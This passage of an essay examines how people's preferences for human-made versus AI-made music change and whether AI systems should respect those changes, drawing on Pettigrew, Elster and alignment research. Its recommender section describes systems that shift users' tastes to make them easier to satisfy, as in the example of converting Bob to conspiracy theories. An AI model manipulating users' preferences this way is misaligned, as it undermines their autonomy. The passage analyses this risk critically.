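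Counting only later values respects the person who has to live with the result. But it would justify any change, including one caused by relentless advertising, as long as the person ends up satisfied.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for counting both, by taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. Suppose Nadia can buy a lifetime subscription to either human or AI music. The human one is worth 10 to her now and the AI one 4, but she expects to value them at 6 and 8 later. If *w* is the weight on her present self:

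**human subscription = 10w + 6(1 − w)**

**AI subscription = 4w + 8(1 − w)**

The human subscription scores higher whenever *w* is above a quarter. With equal weights it scores 8 and the AI one 6. But if she weights each self by how long it will last, and expects four more years with her present values and 36 with the later ones, *w* is 0.1 and the AI subscription scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.4. The answer depends on the weights, and reasonable people could choose different ones. Adding the scores also only makes sense if a 10 now and an 8 later are on the same scale, which can't be established from her choices.

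Another option is to ask what Nadia would endorse if she knew more and thought about it carefully. This deals well with mistaken beliefs, but learning more about AI work can either raise or lower people's opinion of it. In the Dayton studies, listening to the music raised people's opinion of it, while in Bara's, learning how AI works lowered people's moral opinion of the pictures. A fully informed Nadia would have both kinds of information, and it's hard to say what she would conclude. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even informed preferences can change through drift or a deliberate choice to live differently, and that the later preferences are then no more rational than the earlier ones.

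### The fox and the grapes

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster took his main example from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but Elster thought this was a poor reason to say that he loses nothing by going without. If the grapes came within reach, the fox would probably want them again, while someone who had tasted them and found them sour would not.

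People who are content with AI music could be like the fox. If human-made songs became expensive or hard to find, they might decide that those songs had never been special. They might also be missing something without noticing. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* describes research in which human-composed music was better at producing the intended emotions, even when listeners said they preferred AI music. Switching to AI music would then be a loss for someone who wants music to evoke a particular emotion, but perhaps not for someone who wants pleasant background noise.

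The attachment to human effort could itself be an adaptation to scarcity. Until recently, nobody could have music without someone spending years learning to compose or play. People may have learned to love the effort because it always came with the music, much as someone who can get only lemons might persuade himself that they are sweet. If so, abundance would free people from a preference they formed because of scarcity.

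Elster's comparison suggests a test for both ideas. Researchers could offer human songs at the old price to people who are content with AI music and see whether they switch back. They could also offer people who love handmade things an equally good machine-made version and see whether the attachment fades. People still prefer to watch humans play chess, which is some evidence that the attachment needn't fade. But most customers apparently gave up painted miniatures without much regret once they could have a photograph, which is evidence that it can.

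The test works less well for someone born in 2030 who grows up listening to AI songs. She has no earlier preference to return to, and if human music doesn't move her, that may just be because it is unfamiliar. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt to deprivation, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. Their argument is convincing when people lack food or schooling, because those things matter whether or not people have learned to live without them. There is no similar agreement that growing up with AI songs harms anyone.

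Adaptation alone therefore doesn't show that something has gone wrong. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that an adaptive preference can be rational if the person endorses it on reflection. The fox might be better off enjoying the berries he can reach than longing for the grapes.

### AI systems that change what they measure

An AI system that recommends music also affects what people get used to. If it plays Nadia AI songs for four years and she then doesn't mind them, it has helped produce the preference it measures. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reports that music platforms are betting that AI's share of listening may not stay tiny. A platform that made this bet would gain from changing its listeners' tastes.

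Carroll and colleagues show that this can happen even if a system's only aim is to satisfy its users. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the system can change. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 because by then he likes them. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

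Making the system plan less far ahead would prevent this conversion, but it could encourage other kinds of influence. A system that considers only the next click has every reason to offer clickbait, even if users later lose trust in it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a weakness in each. Applied to Nadia, they would work roughly like this:

| What the system tries to maximise | What could go wrong |
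|---|---|
| Her satisfaction at each moment | It changes her tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Her final opinion of everything it did | It can influence her however it likes, provided she ends up pleased |
| Satisfaction by her original tastes | It holds her to tastes she might have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the tastes she would have had without the system | It won't help her develop better tastes, and may still influence her |
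| Her satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her tastes develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her satisfaction with the next song only | It can still influence her, and it plans badly |
| Satisfaction by whichever tastes its designers think are correct | The designers have to decide what she ought to like |
| Results that all her possible selves prefer to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

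The model can't show which influence is acceptable. A service that gradually taught Nadia to enjoy jazz could have the same mathematical structure as one that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but most people would judge them differently. Several of the aims also require a baseline, meaning what Nadia's tastes would have been if the system had done nothing, and it is hard to say what doing nothing means for a music service. Even Deezer's policy of not recommending AI tracks influences what listeners get used to, as recommending them would.

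Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI shouldn't target preferences at all, because people form them from deeper values and reasons. They think a general-purpose AI system should aim to be a good assistant, one that admits when it is unsure what someone values and leaves hard choices to that person. It would let people's values change through exploration and reflection but wouldn't manipulate those values. If Nadia asked for something relaxing, it might play an AI-generated song, but it would tell her that AI made the song if it thought she might care.

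This is a sensible description of good help, but it mostly shifts the disagreement to how the description should be applied. Someone still has to decide when introducing a person to new music becomes manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and think society should set the standards collectively.

Even a well-meaning assistant would have trouble telling when someone's values had changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs.

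Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went along, relying more on the factors they thought most important. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they found that they couldn't tell the two apart from choices alone. Programs trained on each person's answers also had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers were unstable.

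These results concern kidneys rather than songs, and two weeks is too short for most values to change, but the results suggest how easily a system could mistake noise for change. Suppose 5% of listeners have really stopped caring who made their music, and 90% of them now give a different answer when asked. If 10% of the other listeners also give a different answer by chance, only about a third of those who switched have really changed their values. Random switches largely cancel out in a big survey, but a personal assistant has only one person's answers.

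### Keeping the choice open

The strongest reason to preserve human-made work is that it could be hard to bring back. If nobody trained as a violinist for 30 years, people who then wanted violinists couldn't get them quickly at any price, because the teachers would be gone too. AI music doesn't carry this risk, because a company can store the program and run it later. Keeping human musicians in work therefore leaves both choices open to future people, whose tastes nobody can predict yet.

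It also costs money, and people who don't care who made their music could fairly object to paying for other people's tastes. Support for music teaching would be easier to justify than a rule that radio stations must play human songs, because teaching preserves the skills without deciding what anyone listens to. Labelling songs as human-made or AI-made would cost even less.

Protecting an option is different from freezing present tastes, which would be a mistake. People disagree now, so someone would have to choose whose tastes to freeze. Some current opinions about AI work also rest on false beliefs, as the listeners who changed their minds within a minute seem to show. Earlier generations would also have chosen badly for later ones. If governments had banned photography in 1839 to protect portrait painters, most families would never have owned a picture of their children.

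An AI system could freeze tastes without anyone passing a law. If its designers trained it to satisfy Nadia's 2026 values, it might steer her back to human songs whenever she grew curious about anything else. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking her again every year might not fix this, because the system would have kept her tastes the same. It would be better to let her try both kinds of music from time to time, at the same price and with honest labels. If she still chose the AI songs, neither the cost of human music nor ignorance about who made the songs could explain her choice.
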